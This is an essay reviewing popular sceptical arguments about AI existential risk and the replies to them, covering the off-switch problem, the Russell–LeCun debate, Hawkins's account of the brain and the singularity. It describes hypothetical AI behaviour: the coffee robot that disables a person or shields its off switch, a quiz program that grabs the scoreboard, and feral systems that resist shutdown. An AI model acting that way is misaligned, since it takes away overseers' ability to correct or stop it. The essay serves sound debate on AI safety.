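In *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust*, a newspaper essay that accompanied their book, Marcus and Davis (2019) traced these failures to three missing concepts: time, space and causality. They asked Google whether George Washington had owned a computer. Answering requires comparing two dates, but none of the first ten results answered the question. A child who sees a cheese grater for the first time can work out what the holes are for, but no program then could connect an object's shape with its use. Nor could a program tell that a photograph of two Siamese cats is ordinary but one of two Derek Jeters is fake.

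They wanted to build these concepts into machines from the start, instead of hoping that a network would learn them from data, and complained that few people in the field were even trying. They also thought this would prevent Bostrom's paperclip scenario. A machine that can only calculate correlations "can't conceptualize harm", they argued, but one that understands time, space and causality could follow a general instruction such as Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being.

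On this view, machines without common sense are too limited to take over the world, and machines with it can be told not to. Each half of the argument leaves something out. Mitchell notes in her 2019 essay that Asimov's stories are about robots that misinterpret his rules. Even a machine that understands a rule perfectly needs a reason to obey it, an objection MIRI had raised against Davis years earlier. And a machine without much common sense might still be dangerous, as Davis himself says in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis*, an interview from August 2019. He thought it would be foolish to build robots that could reproduce themselves cheaply, even robots with no intelligence at all, for the same reason that it was foolish to bring rabbits to Australia.

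*Rebooting AI* is more cautious than its reputation suggests. Marcus and Davis saw "few risks in the current regime", but they wanted close supervision of any research on robots that design other robots, and they warned against assuming that people could deal with whatever they invented. They borrowed most of their advice from ordinary engineering, where people build lifts to carry ten times the expected load and add a second brake in case the first fails.

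Davis also gave AI Impacts some numbers, which few writers of popular books have done. He would be surprised if AI reached human level across the board within 50 years, and he put the chance that autonomous AI would be one of our major problems within the next 200 years at less than one in a hundred. The first estimate can't explain most of his confidence in the second, because 200 years leaves plenty of time for a breakthrough even on his schedule. He gave two other reasons. One was that intelligence does not bring unlimited power, since Neolithic villagers could still kill a genius of 2019 sent back to their village. The other was that people could build in an off switch and enough morality to prevent "spectacularly foolish and evil things". If either reason is wrong, his long timeline is much less reassuring.

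### Larson on guessing explanations

Larson, a computer scientist who had founded AI companies, tried to say more exactly what machines lacked. He told Mind Matters (2021) that his book was about the three known types of inference. A wet street, the example TechTalks' *Abductive inference* uses to explain his argument, shows how they differ:

- Deduction applies a rule. Rain always wets the street, and it has rained, so the street is wet.
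- Induction generalises from cases. The street was wet after each of the last hundred showers, so rain probably always wets it.
- Abduction guesses an explanation. The street is wet, and rain would account for that, so perhaps it has rained.

Abduction is not logically valid, because a burst pipe would also explain the wet street. It works only if people can pick out a plausible explanation from what Larson calls "a background of effectively infinite possibilities". He took the idea from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, and he thinks people use abduction all the time. Copernicus used it when he put the Sun at the centre of the planets before there was much evidence for the idea. Edgar Allan Poe's detective Dupin uses it to work out from baffling clues that an orangutan committed the murders. A reader uses it with the bottle and the cup, by guessing what situation would make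 sense of the sentence.

*Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, William Hasselberger's long review in The New Atlantis, describes how Larson applied this argument to the history of AI. Early programs worked by deduction from rules that experts wrote by hand, and machine learning works by induction from data. Neither is abduction, which nobody knows how to program. Researchers tried in the 1980s and 1990s, but The Next Web (2021) describes their efforts as flawed. Larson therefore denied that success at games was a step towards general intelligence. "Manhattan isn't Atari or Go", because a street corner lacks the fixed rules and single objective of a game.

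Induction has limits. Tech Monitor illustrates them with Bertrand Russell's turkey, which is fed at nine every morning, concludes that it always will be, and is wrong on Christmas Eve. But Larson infers what a system can do from how it learned, and the two can differ. Natural selection produced brains that can guess explanations, even though the process itself involves no guessing. A network trained to predict the writing of scientists and detectives might likewise pick up some of their ability to reason. Perhaps it won't, but finding out requires examining what the trained system does, because calling its training "induction" doesn't settle the question.

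Hasselberger had the opposite complaint, that Larson had conceded too much. He thought a machine could learn to guess explanations and still not understand *Othello*, because understanding love or betrayal requires having a life in which they matter. He quotes the philosopher John Haugeland: "The trouble with Artificial Intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." This may be true of human understanding, but it doesn't make machines safe. The argument for existential risk depends on a machine being better than people at prediction and planning, and a machine could be better at both without caring about anyone.

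### "Many decades, if not centuries"

Mitchell makes two separate arguments in one sentence of her 2019 essay. In brackets, she writes that building a generally intelligent machine "will take many decades, if not centuries". In the rest of the sentence, which is about how such a machine would acquire its goals, she denies the orthogonality thesis. If that second argument is right, it would apply equally to a machine built next year.

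According to the timing argument, general intelligence requires understanding, and no known method gives a machine understanding, so general intelligence must wait for discoveries nobody has made. In *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI*, Mitchell (2020) calls this obstacle "the barrier of meaning", a phrase she takes from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who wondered in 1986 whether AI would ever crash it.

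Earlier forecasts of human-level AI proved too optimistic, which supports Mitchell's view. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. A few years later Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, expected the problem of creating AI to be "substantially solved" within a generation. Mitchell explains that such forecasts fail because people see a machine do something that is hard for humans and suppose that the easy things will soon follow. The things people find easy, such as seeing, walking and chatting, rest on abilities that evolution took a very long time to produce and that we are hardly aware of using. Chess and algebra feel hard to us because we are bad at them. Kaplan's comparison with climbing a tree to reach the Moon reflects the same thinking, and Mitchell traces the comparison to the engineer Stuart Dreyfus.

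All this is a good reason to distrust a confident early date, but a weaker reason to believe in a late one, which is also a forecast. If researchers don't know what is missing, they can't tell how long it will take to find. Mitchell acknowledged in 2021 that they still disagreed about whether larger networks and more data would be enough, so it was not certain that anything was missing. She also cited surveys of AI researchers from 2016 and 2018, in which the median answer gave human-level AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2060. Her evidence supported doubt better than it supported her claim, in a 2018 newspaper article quoted in Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning*, to be "certain" that the latest predictions of imminent human-level AI would fall short.

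It is also unclear what would count as evidence against Mitchell's view. When machines failed at Winograd schemas, their failure was evidence that they lacked common sense. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that language models had passed 90 per cent by 2019. Mitchell replied in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* (2021) that they might have used shortcuts, as in the racecar example. Her suspicion was fair, and it can be checked, for instance by giving credit only when a program gets both sentences of a pair right, which a guesser will do only a quarter of the time. But someone who counts the failures and discounts the successes should say in advance what would change her mind. Davis did so when AI Impacts asked him. He said he would be impressed by a program that could read a simple story or watch a film and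 answer questions about it, and that startling progress in understanding would bring his predicted dates forward and make the safety problem harder.

Russell thinks the date matters less than the sceptics suppose. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on *Human Compatible*, he asks what we would do if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to act. When to start depends on both how long we have and how long the solution will take. If superintelligent AI is 50 years away and making it safe takes 40, we have ten years to spare, but nobody knows either number, so we may have none.

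Russell is right that there may be work to do now even if the danger is far off. His forecast was not so different from Mitchell's. She quotes him as expecting superintelligent AI "in the lifetime of my children", which could easily mean several decades. They disagreed more about what to do in the meantime.

Mitchell's better reply to Russell is that early work may be wasted. Astronomers know what an asteroid is and can calculate its path, but in 2019 nobody could describe the machine that safety researchers were preparing for. She wrote that without more insight into intelligence, speculation about aligning a superintelligence could not be a basis for policy. Davis called Russell's proposal to build machines that are unsure what people want "too clever by half", and thought it missed what the real problems would be. This is a serious point about which work to do first, but it does not justify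 doing none. It also implies that Mitchell's own field, the study of how machines understand things, is part of the preparation.

### Goals that grow with the mind

Mitchell's second argument is that a machine's goals would develop along with the common sense that tempers them. Her 2021 paper cites work by psychologists and neuroscientists who study embodied cognition and have found that thinking is closely tied to perception, movement and emotion. The brain's systems for thought are richly linked to its systems for sensing and moving, and many abstract ideas seem to be built on physical ones. Mitchell concludes that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a "pure" rationality that could be separated from feelings and culture and then directed at any goal.

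She also doubts that a thinking machine would keep the advantages of a computer. She draws on Hofstadter, who asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered, "perhaps not". Our neurons perform elaborate calculations, but we can't use them to add up a grocery bill, and a thinking machine might have no better access to its own circuits. Even so, a person with a pocket calculator can add very fast, and nothing would stop a thinking machine from using one too.

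Mitchell says of the wider claim, "I can't prove it", and the evidence does not prove it either. All of it comes from humans, who evolved with bodies and in groups. It shows that intelligence and emotion are hard to separate in us, but not whether they are inseparable in everything that could think.

Russell takes his evidence from narrow systems, but Mitchell's claim is about general ones. Russell points out that making a self-driving car a better driver does not lead it to refuse addresses divisible by 17, and that the algorithms behind game-playing programs work with any reward their makers choose. In 2019 neither Russell nor Mitchell had seen a general intelligence that was not human.

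Russell comes closer to addressing Mitchell's argument when he answers the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the problems it was causing. Russell gives the usual reply, that the program could understand them and not care. Mitchell could accept this about a program with a fixed objective and still say that no general intelligence would have a fixed objective.

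A simpler reply is that capable people also hold terrible goals. In January 1942 fifteen senior German officials, eight of them with doctorates, met at Wannsee, outside Berlin, to organise the murder of Europe's Jews. They had grown up in human society, had emotions and bodies, and had enough common sense and social judgment to run a modern state. These are all the things Mitchell expects to temper a machine's goals, but they did not stop the officials from planning genocide.

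The reply answers only part of Mitchell's argument. The men at Wannsee had recognisably human motives, such as hatred and ambition, so she may still be right that a mind raised among people would not end up with a goal as strange as filling the universe with paperclips. Human wickedness is not enough to support the orthogonality thesis, which covers almost any goal. But the danger does not depend on the whole thesis, only on a very capable mind being able to want something dreadful, which history shows is possible. Such people are usually stopped by others who are about as clever and far more numerous, but the people facing a superintelligence might be neither.

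## The view that machines have no malice, consciousness or desires

Mitchell, Marcus and Davis took comfort mainly in how much machines still could not do. Other popular authors have argued that even a brilliant machine would not turn on people, because it would not want anything. This argument does not depend on such machines being far off. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, had a gut feeling that the great breakthrough in machine learning would come within our lifetime. Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm and later became a neuroscientist, guessed in 2020 that scientists would understand the brain well enough to copy its intelligence within 20 years. Neither man thought the resulting machines would threaten our existence.

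### Tools and a quiz champion

The breakthrough Domingos envisions in *The Master Algorithm* (2015) is a single algorithm that could learn anything from data. Given enough patients' records, it would learn to diagnose and cure cancer. In a passage about work, he tells readers, "The computer is your tool, not your adversary."

Domingos gave his reasons in 2018, in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them*. He wrote that AI systems have "no will of their own". People give a program a goal, such as finding the shortest route from a hotel to the airport, and the program determines only how to reach it. Practice makes it better at the task but doesn't change the goal. People can also check the results and impose constraints, such as obeying the rules of the road. He thinks AI is no more likely to turn on us than "your hand is to slap you", and that we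 fear it because we project will and consciousness onto it, with Hollywood's encouragement.

He even counted the lack of feeling as a moral advantage. He told Worrall (2015), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Revolutionize Our Lives*, that robot soldiers could be more humane than human ones because they "don't get angry or frightened or vengeful". He wanted to ban people, rather than robots, from combat. His argument makes sense for atrocities that soldiers commit in rage or panic. But soldiers also refuse orders out of pity or shame, which a robot without feelings would not do.

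Toby Walsh, a computer scientist in Australia, made a similar case in a talk that was mostly about jobs. His example was Watson, the IBM program that had beaten the human champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Walsh (2015) said that Watson will not wake up one morning tired of game shows and decide to take over the universe, because that is "just not in its code", and that it has no desire except to improve its score. He put the Terminator at least 50 to 100 years away and told his audience to worry about autonomous systems and unemployment instead. He later published two popular guides to AI, *It's Alive!* (2017) and *2062* (2018).

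This is hard to fault as an answer to anyone who expects a computer to get bored and rebel. But Bostrom was also describing a machine that pursues nothing except its score. Watson was harmless because it could do little besides answer questions. A far more capable program with the same goal might get hold of the questions beforehand or take control of the scoreboard, even if it never got bored with *Jeopardy!* Domingos's description has the same gap. He points out that a learning program discards solutions that make no progress towards its goal, but nothing similar makes it discard one that reaches the goal in a way nobody wanted.

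### Hawkins and the old brain

In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Hawkins devotes a chapter to the existential risks of machine intelligence. He divides the brain into the neocortex, which builds models of the world, and everything else, which he calls the old brain. According to *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, an account of his debate with the writer Sam Harris, the desires for safety, food, sex and sleep come from the old brain, as does the fear of death. Hawkins told Harris that there was risk in AI but no existential risk, because we would give machines a neocortex and leave out the old brain.

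He compares the neocortex to a map, which can show someone how to get to a place but has no desire to go there. He illustrates the division of labour between the neocortex and the old brain with a hungry animal. The neocortex identifies two routes to food, one along a river and one across a field where tigers live, but has no preference between them. The old brain reacts to the threat of tigers and rules out the second route.

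Many neuroscientists would dispute this anatomy, because reptiles and birds have a structure related to the neocortex, and the human neocortex does not work alone. But even if Hawkins is right, a machine that only builds maps would do nothing until somebody asked it a question, and people want machines that do things. Hawkins himself hopes intelligent machines will build a habitat for humans on Mars, and remarks that nobody would want to send construction robots there and find them lying around in the sun. So engineers must replace the old brain with something that judges which of the machine's plans are good. It need not include hunger or fear of death, but it must favour a finished habitat over other outcomes. The fourth step of the argument for existential risk is about how hard it is to get that preference right.

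South China Morning Post's *In A Thousand Brains, Jeff Hawkins presents his theory of intelligence* describes the struggle between the neocortex and the old brain as an underlying theme of Hawkins's book, and Hawkins wants the neocortex to win. People already override their old drives when they diet or use contraception. If human intelligence can depart from the purposes that evolution gave it, engineers can't simply assume that a machine's intelligence will keep to the purposes they give it.

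The one danger Hawkins does see in machines is self-replication, or making copies of themselves. On the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Jeff Hawkins*, he said that people confuse self-replication with intelligence, and that viruses have no intelligence but could still wipe us out. He advised "don't ever, ever create a self-replicating system", but doubted that anyone would manage it within a hundred years, since a factory that builds factories would have to mine its own materials and find its own energy. That is a good reason not to expect self-replicating robots soon, but it is less reassuring about software, which needs only a computer to copy itself to. After ChatGPT appeared, he repeated to Sima, in *AI will not destroy humanity*, that AI "will not turn on us and destroy humanity".

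### Consciousness and the Terminator plot

Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, called his 2020 history of AI *The Road to Conscious Machines*. According to the publisher's description, reproduced on the Chinese book site Douban, the field's "ultimate dream" is machines that are like us, "conscious and self-aware". One chapter is called "How We Imagine Things Might Go Wrong" and the next "How Things Might Actually Go Wrong".

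In *Transcript for Interview with Michael Wooldridge* (Bi, 2025), Wooldridge described an imagined scenario in which machines become as intelligent as we are, improve themselves, and escape our control. He called this the plot of *Terminator* and "deeply implausible". He thinks it holds people's attention because it resembles a parent's worst nightmare, in which you raise a child and the child turns on you. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* has the same plot. He acknowledged that serious people worry about the scenario because it would be so bad that the risk deserves thought, even if they think it improbable. But he complained that the subject crowds out discussion of other dangers.

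The comparison with Frankenstein explains why the fear is popular but doesn't settle whether it is justified, because a story can resemble a myth and still be true. Whether machines are conscious is a separate question from whether they are dangerous, though much of the public debate has confused the two. In *Can a machine think?*, a review of Wooldridge's book for *Physics World*, Curtis (2020) reports that Wooldridge expects "strong AI", meaning conscious, self-aware, autonomous machines, may remain a fantasy for many years. Wooldridge thinks such a machine would need what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want.

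None of the five steps in Bostrom's argument mentions consciousness. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without, as far as anyone knows, experiencing anything, and a machine could in principle predict what people will do and plan around it in the same way. Anyone who makes consciousness the goal of AI will naturally assume that danger arrives with it, and worry less because consciousness looks remote. But Curtis also mentions a DeepMind program that taught itself video games by trial and error and, in one of them, found a winning strategy its designers had not thought of. It needed no inner life to do that, and the same ability makes a badly chosen goal risky.

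### Why a machine might have no drive to dominate

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer then at Facebook, developed these scattered reassurances into a full argument in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It helps an animal reach its goals but does not supply them. Natural selection built the drive to survive into the nervous systems of even the simplest creatures. Among our ancestors, who were often violent, intelligence also helped individuals dominate others and leave more offspring, so we associate intelligence with ambition.

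Other intelligent animals suggest that intelligence can exist without a drive to dominate. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Orangutans mostly live alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun conclude that the drive to dominate goes with testosterone more than with intelligence. They argue that a machine, which did not evolve, would have such a drive only if somebody built it in, and that nobody has a reason to. The psychologist Steven Pinker had made much the same point about what he called the "Robopocalypse" in a chapter of *Enlightenment Now* (2018), which appeared in Popular Science as *We’re told to fear robots*. In a line that Russell quotes, Pinker said that frightening stories about AI "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept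 of intelligence".

Zador, LeCun and Hawkins separate goals from intelligence, much as Bostrom does in the orthogonality thesis. This conflicts with Mitchell's view that a machine's goals would grow along with its intelligence. A reader would struggle to accept both views, because intelligence that doesn't give a machine any goals can't give it good ones.

Some machines do evolve. Domingos describes a Columbia University laboratory where primitive robots try to crawl or fly. The researchers mix and mutate the designs of the best performers and print the next generation, and after thousands of generations they get robot spiders and dragonflies. More worryingly, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that market competition will subject all advanced AI to natural selection. AI systems vary, some last and spread better than others, and developers copy the features of the successful ones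 into later systems. Those are the standard minimum conditions for natural selection, which tends to favour selfishness.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that this looks more like domestication. Dog breeders also select some animals over others, and they choose docile ones. The Columbia robots compete at crawling because the researchers made crawling the test. But Boudry and Friederich accept part of Hendrycks's case. If superintelligent systems ever went "feral", reproducing without human supervision, selection would favour the ones that resisted being switched off. So they agree with Hawkins about what to avoid, and they give a better reason.

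Large language models raise a difficulty that Zador and LeCun did not discuss in 2019. These models learn from what people have written, and people did evolve. A model that can convincingly portray an ambitious politician has learned something about ambition, even though nobody built ambition into it. Researchers would need experiments to find out whether it ever acts on what it has learned.

If the evolutionary argument holds, several popular fears are unfounded. A machine would not hate us, since hatred is an evolved emotion. It would not resent being a servant, since that requires pride or a wish for freedom. Even if it somehow became conscious, consciousness alone would not make it want power. Many people have these fears, and the popular authors were right to answer them. But a machine with no feelings about people can also do harm while pursuing the goal it was given.

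### Fetching the coffee

Russell's favourite illustration is a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. It can't do that once it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Omohundro's chess-playing robot illustrates the same point, but Russell's became famous, partly because he used it against LeCun by name. Russell also uses it to answer the common remark that we could always switch a dangerous machine off. He says that a superintelligent machine would have thought of that, and that we could no more switch it off than beat AlphaGo "just by putting stones on the right squares".

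Russell and LeCun argued about this in the comments on LeCun's announcement of the Terminator essay. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange. Russell said that the point was simple mathematics, and described a toy model to prove it. In it, a robot earns a reward only for delivering the coffee. A person in the room might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person.

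Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and the chance that the person intervenes is p. The robot's expected score is 1 − p if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. So it presses the button however small p is, even though nobody gave it any hatred or survival instinct.

Zador replied that a real robot would risk failure if it attacked people, because they would fight back. If the attack fails with probability q, pressing the button is worth 1 − q, and the robot presses it only if q is smaller than p. Zador's point is correct, and it shows how much the toy model leaves out. But the risk of failure protects people only while they are strong enough that attacking them isn't worth it.

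LeCun's main answer was that engineers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. He said that cars without brakes would kill people, but nobody builds them. In the toy model, a safeguard might be a penalty of h points for hurting anyone. Pressing the button is then worth 1 − h, and the robot leaves the person alone if h is larger than p.

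A penalty for hurting people doesn't solve the problem of the off switch. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could put an impenetrable force field around the switch instead of killing anybody. The force field hurts no one, so the robot would avoid the penalty and earn the full point. Zador meant this to show that murder is only one of many solutions, and a strange one to focus on. Russell replied that researchers are also trying to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. The engineers could add a second penalty for protecting the switch, but they would then have to look for the next loophole. Richard Mallah, another participant, thought there were too many such caveats to include them all.

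LeCun also argued that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, so people can switch it off then. This is true of an errand, but many useful jobs, such as running a power grid, never finish. He also said that people could add new terms to the goal whenever a machine misbehaved. But a robot whose only goal is to deliver coffee has a reason to avoid hearing its owner change the order to tea, because the change would leave the coffee undelivered. LeCun also proposed building a second machine to police the first, on the grounds that a specialised machine beats a general one with the same computing power. The second machine would need a well-chosen goal too, and Russell called Zador's version of the idea "terrifying".

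An argument about Facebook gave both sides some evidence. LeCun used the company as an example of how quickly people can fix a bad goal. He said it had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had since stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell answered that this supported his own point. Clever people had put the wrong goal into a very powerful system, which LeCun had said only stupid people would do. Still, they noticed and changed it, as LeCun said they would, though this was an easy case because Facebook's software did nothing to stop them.

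Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, tried to sum up the remaining disagreement. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of getting machines' goals right, while Russell would not. The figure was only an illustration, but it shows why even a small risk matters, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths.

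*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a more recent philosophy paper, gives the sceptics some support by denying Bostrom's claim that a rational agent will protect its goals. If the robot's goal changes from fetching coffee to fetching tea, it has not failed at any goal it has, because it no longer has the coffee goal. This may well be right about what rationality requires, but it doesn't apply to switching the robot off, since a robot that loses power halfway to the kitchen never changed its goal. And before the order changes, the robot still has the coffee goal and may act on it, whether or not rationality requires it to.

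The sceptics have a stronger argument when they say that nobody has to build a machine with one overriding goal. Russell's proof is about a machine that values only coffee, and he himself proposes that people stop building machines with fixed goals. But LeCun also expected engineers to be able to "directly modify" a machine's goals, which he thought would make machines much easier to control than people. No line of code in a large language model specifies its goal. Its makers train it until it behaves well and then infer its goals, so the self-preservation experiments that Uuk and colleagues graded matter more to this dispute than another proof would.

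### Which authors considered misaligned goals

| Author | Why the machine is safe | Treatment of misaligned goals |
|---|---|---|
| Domingos, 2018 | It has no will and pursues only goals that people set | Brief, as a warning to users |
| Walsh, 2015 talk | It desires nothing except its score | None |
| Hawkins, 2021 | It has no old brain | Direct: he describes the problem and rejects it |
| Wooldridge, 2025 interview | The takeover story is an implausible film plot | None in his account of the Terminator plot |
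| Zador and LeCun, 2019 | It did not evolve a drive to dominate | None in the essay, apart from citing Asimov's law against harming humans; extensive in the debate |

To his credit, Domingos warns late in his article that an AI system may follow an order literally and miss what the person meant. He says we should think twice before telling a self-driving car to get us to the airport on time at all costs. This is a small-scale version of Russell's worry. Domingos does not connect it with his earlier claim that machines cannot turn on us, presumably because a reckless car endangers its passengers and not the human species. He relies on people to check what machines produce, which works for a route to the airport but less well for a plan that nobody can understand.

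Collins (2017), in *Pedro Domingos's The Master Algorithm*, found a related omission in the book. Domingos expects people's personal algorithms to deal with one another and make all our lives happier, but gives little thought to what happens when those algorithms have different objectives. In Domingos's 2018 article, each person has a "digital double" that haggles with car dealers' bots. Even if every bot served its owner perfectly, the result could be bad for people whose bots are worse.

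Hawkins goes further than Domingos and describes the problem accurately, calling it goal misalignment and comparing it to the Sorcerer's Apprentice. He says it depends on two improbable things, the first being that a machine would accept our first request and then ignore all later ones. He asks why anyone would design such a machine. Nobody would do it on purpose, but the coffee example shows how it could happen anyway, because a machine that fully accepts the first request has a reason to resist the second.

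Hawkins also thinks it improbable that the machine could gather enough resources to defeat every human effort to stop it. It would need to control most of the world's communications, production and transport, or have something to blackmail us with, such as nuclear weapons. Hawkins points out that we already guard against people who might do this. No one person controls the whole internet, and launching a nuclear missile takes more than one person. This objection does not depend on what the machine wants, so Russell's coffee robot does not answer it. How reassuring it is depends on whether people keep dividing power this way once it becomes cheaper to let machines run things.

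## The view that the singularity is a myth

Domingos and Hawkins were arguing about what goals a very intelligent machine would have. Other popular authors were sceptical of the singularity, and especially of Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who did most to make the idea famous. Kurzweil looks forward to the singularity, so refuting him does not seem to address the fear of extinction. Several books nevertheless treat his forecast and Bostrom's warning as one claim.

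### Kurzweil's forecast

Kurzweil (2024) starts *The Singularity is Nearer* from the price of computing, calculating that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, when he published *The Singularity Is Near*. That is between 13 and 14 doublings in roughly 18 years, or one every sixteen months. His chart of the trend begins in 1939, before the invention of the transistor. He expects the trend to continue when transistors can shrink no further, because of what he calls the law of accelerating returns, by which each advance in an information technology makes the next one easier to design.

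Since 1999 Kurzweil has predicted that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, which he takes to require common sense as well as fluent language. He notes that such a machine would have to hide some of its abilities, because instant answers to hard mathematics would give it away. He expects people to begin connecting their brains to computers in the cloud in the 2030s, adding layers of artificial neurons that run millions of times faster than natural ones. He therefore thinks AI will be part of us and will not compete with us. By 2045, he predicts, this will have expanded human intelligence millions of times over, which he calls the singularity. He uses the word as a metaphor for a change too large for us to comprehend and does not expect anything to become infinite.

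Kurzweil, the best-known optimist in this literature, accepts that existential risk is real. He writes that if people fail to meet the challenges along the way to the future he forecasts, "our very survival is in question". He gives a chapter to the dangers, including an engineered pandemic and a chain reaction of self-replicating machines, and thinks there are promising ways to reduce them.

For years most experts thought Kurzweil's 2029 date was absurdly early. He reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus favoured the 2040s or 2050s until recently, but by May 2022 their consensus matched his date, and it later moved as early as 2026. He also reports that in October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an AI expert at MIT, said that describing the content of a picture would be among the hardest things for a machine to do, and thought it was at least twenty years off. Google showed a program that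 could do it the following month. This doesn't prove Kurzweil's theory, since a forecaster can get a date right for the wrong reasons, but critics can no longer dismiss the date as eccentric.

### Faster computers and better programs

The most common objection is that Kurzweil measures hardware, which improves exponentially, while intelligence depends on software, which does not. Wooldridge titled part of *The Road to Conscious Machines* "The Singularity Is Bullshit", and Bi asked him about this in their interview. According to *Michael Wooldridge*, a reader's note on the book, his main reason is that singularity forecasts rest on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, while the software that limits AI develops much more slowly.

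Boden similarly argued in the last chapter of *AI: Its Nature and Future* (2016) that more computing power and data would not be enough for human-level AI without better theories of how minds work. Steven Pinker had likewise written in 2008 that processing power "is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems".

An example from Kurzweil's own book shows both how much hardware can do and where it stops helping. The General Problem Solver, a program from 1959, proved statements in logic by combining basic rules. If it has ten rules to choose from at each step and the proof takes twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. At one operation per sequence, a 1959 computer performing about 100,000 operations a second would have needed some 30 million years to try them all, while a Google cloud machine of 2023 would need about four seconds.

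But if the proof takes forty steps, there are 10⁴⁰ sequences, and the Google machine would need about 12 trillion years to try them all. Each extra step multiplies the work by ten, and at Kurzweil's rate computers take nearly four and a half years to become ten times cheaper. Finding long proofs therefore requires a way to guess which steps are worth trying, which cheaper chips do not provide.

The objection that more hardware does not by itself produce better software was stronger before deep learning, because a neural network gets its skills from data rather than from a programmer. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) conceded that recent advances in speech and image recognition had come largely from bigger data sets and bigger networks, both of which need more processing power. In such systems, extra hardware has much the same effect as better software. People still had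 to invent new learning methods, so the objection kept some of its force.

### Walsh's six arguments

Walsh's paper is more careful than most of the popular treatments, and he repeated several of its arguments in his books. He defines the singularity as the point at which a machine can redesign itself to become more intelligent, after which its intelligence grows exponentially and soon exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. He gives six reasons to doubt that this will happen.

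One argument against the singularity is that speed alone does not bring intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) responds by citing Bostrom's suggestion that a machine might think up to a million times faster than a person, and work by the researcher Kaj Sotala on how better mental representations could also improve the quality of thought. The comparison with a dog is also weak for a machine that can do what a human researcher does. Extra speed does not help the dog because it cannot play chess at all, but a competent researcher who worked a thousand times faster would get a great deal done.

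Walsh also denies that human intelligence is a natural tipping point. Copernicus and Darwin showed that we are less special than we thought, and he expects AI to provide further evidence of this. The usual reply is that the human level matters because humans design AI, so a machine at that level could take over the job. Walsh thinks this reply assumes its conclusion, because people may be clever enough to build a machine as clever as themselves without that machine being clever enough to start runaway self-improvement.

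He considers one of his strongest arguments to be that being good at a task is different from being good at improving oneself. Learning to recognise speech does not teach a program to design better learning programs. He wrote that every improvement to deep learning had been "hard won by applying our own intelligence". People, too, can learn chess or French far more easily than they can learn to learn.

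Then there are diminishing returns. Early progress in AI is often easy and later progress hard, and a machine could improve itself forever without getting very far. In Walsh's example, each improvement is half the size of the one before, and the machine never gets beyond double its starting intelligence:

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

The arithmetic is right, but the ceiling depends on how quickly the improvements shrink. If each improvement is nine-tenths of the one before, again starting from 1/2, the total approaches 6. If the improvements shrink more gradually, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, there is no ceiling, although growth becomes extremely slow. Diminishing returns therefore make an explosion less likely, but they do not limit machines to roughly our level. Walsh also cites Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, who thought that understanding the mind would need ever more specialised knowledge,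 and called this the "complexity brake".

His other two arguments concern absolute limits. The first is that physics imposes limits, such as the speed of light, and Walsh suspects that intelligence may have limits of its own. The second comes from computational complexity, the study of how much work problems require. For some problems, the work grows so fast with size that even exponentially improving computers can't keep up, as with the forty-step proof, and no computer will ever solve certain other problems. Walsh acknowledges that practical programs often get by with good approximations, but he points out that these have theoretical limits too.

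These arguments count against unlimited growth, but they have little bearing on whether machines could surpass us, because the same limits apply to human brains. Walsh admits we have no reason to think we are near those limits. To outwit people, a machine would only have to do better than them at solvable problems.

In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), Yampolskiy, one of the most alarmed writers in the field, went through all six of Walsh's arguments and found that he had already made similar ones. He reached similar conclusions but thought a singularity more likely than Walsh did. The arguments probably do little to settle how likely a singularity is, since a sceptic and an alarmist can share most of them.

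### Three claims under one name

Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, tried to clarify the debate for policymakers and concluded that people were using "singularity" to mean several different things. He asked, for example, whether a writer meant artificial intelligence or the amplification of human intelligence. Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines is mostly amplification, while Good and Bostrom were writing about machines.

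| Claim | What drives it | Date | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's exponential trend | Computing gets cheaper at a steady rate | Human-level AI by 2029, singularity in 2045 | They merge with AI and flourish, if they manage the dangers |
| Good's intelligence explosion | Machines design better machines | None needed | Machines leave them far behind in intelligence |
| Bostrom's misalignment argument | A very capable machine has the wrong goals | None needed | They may die out or lose control |

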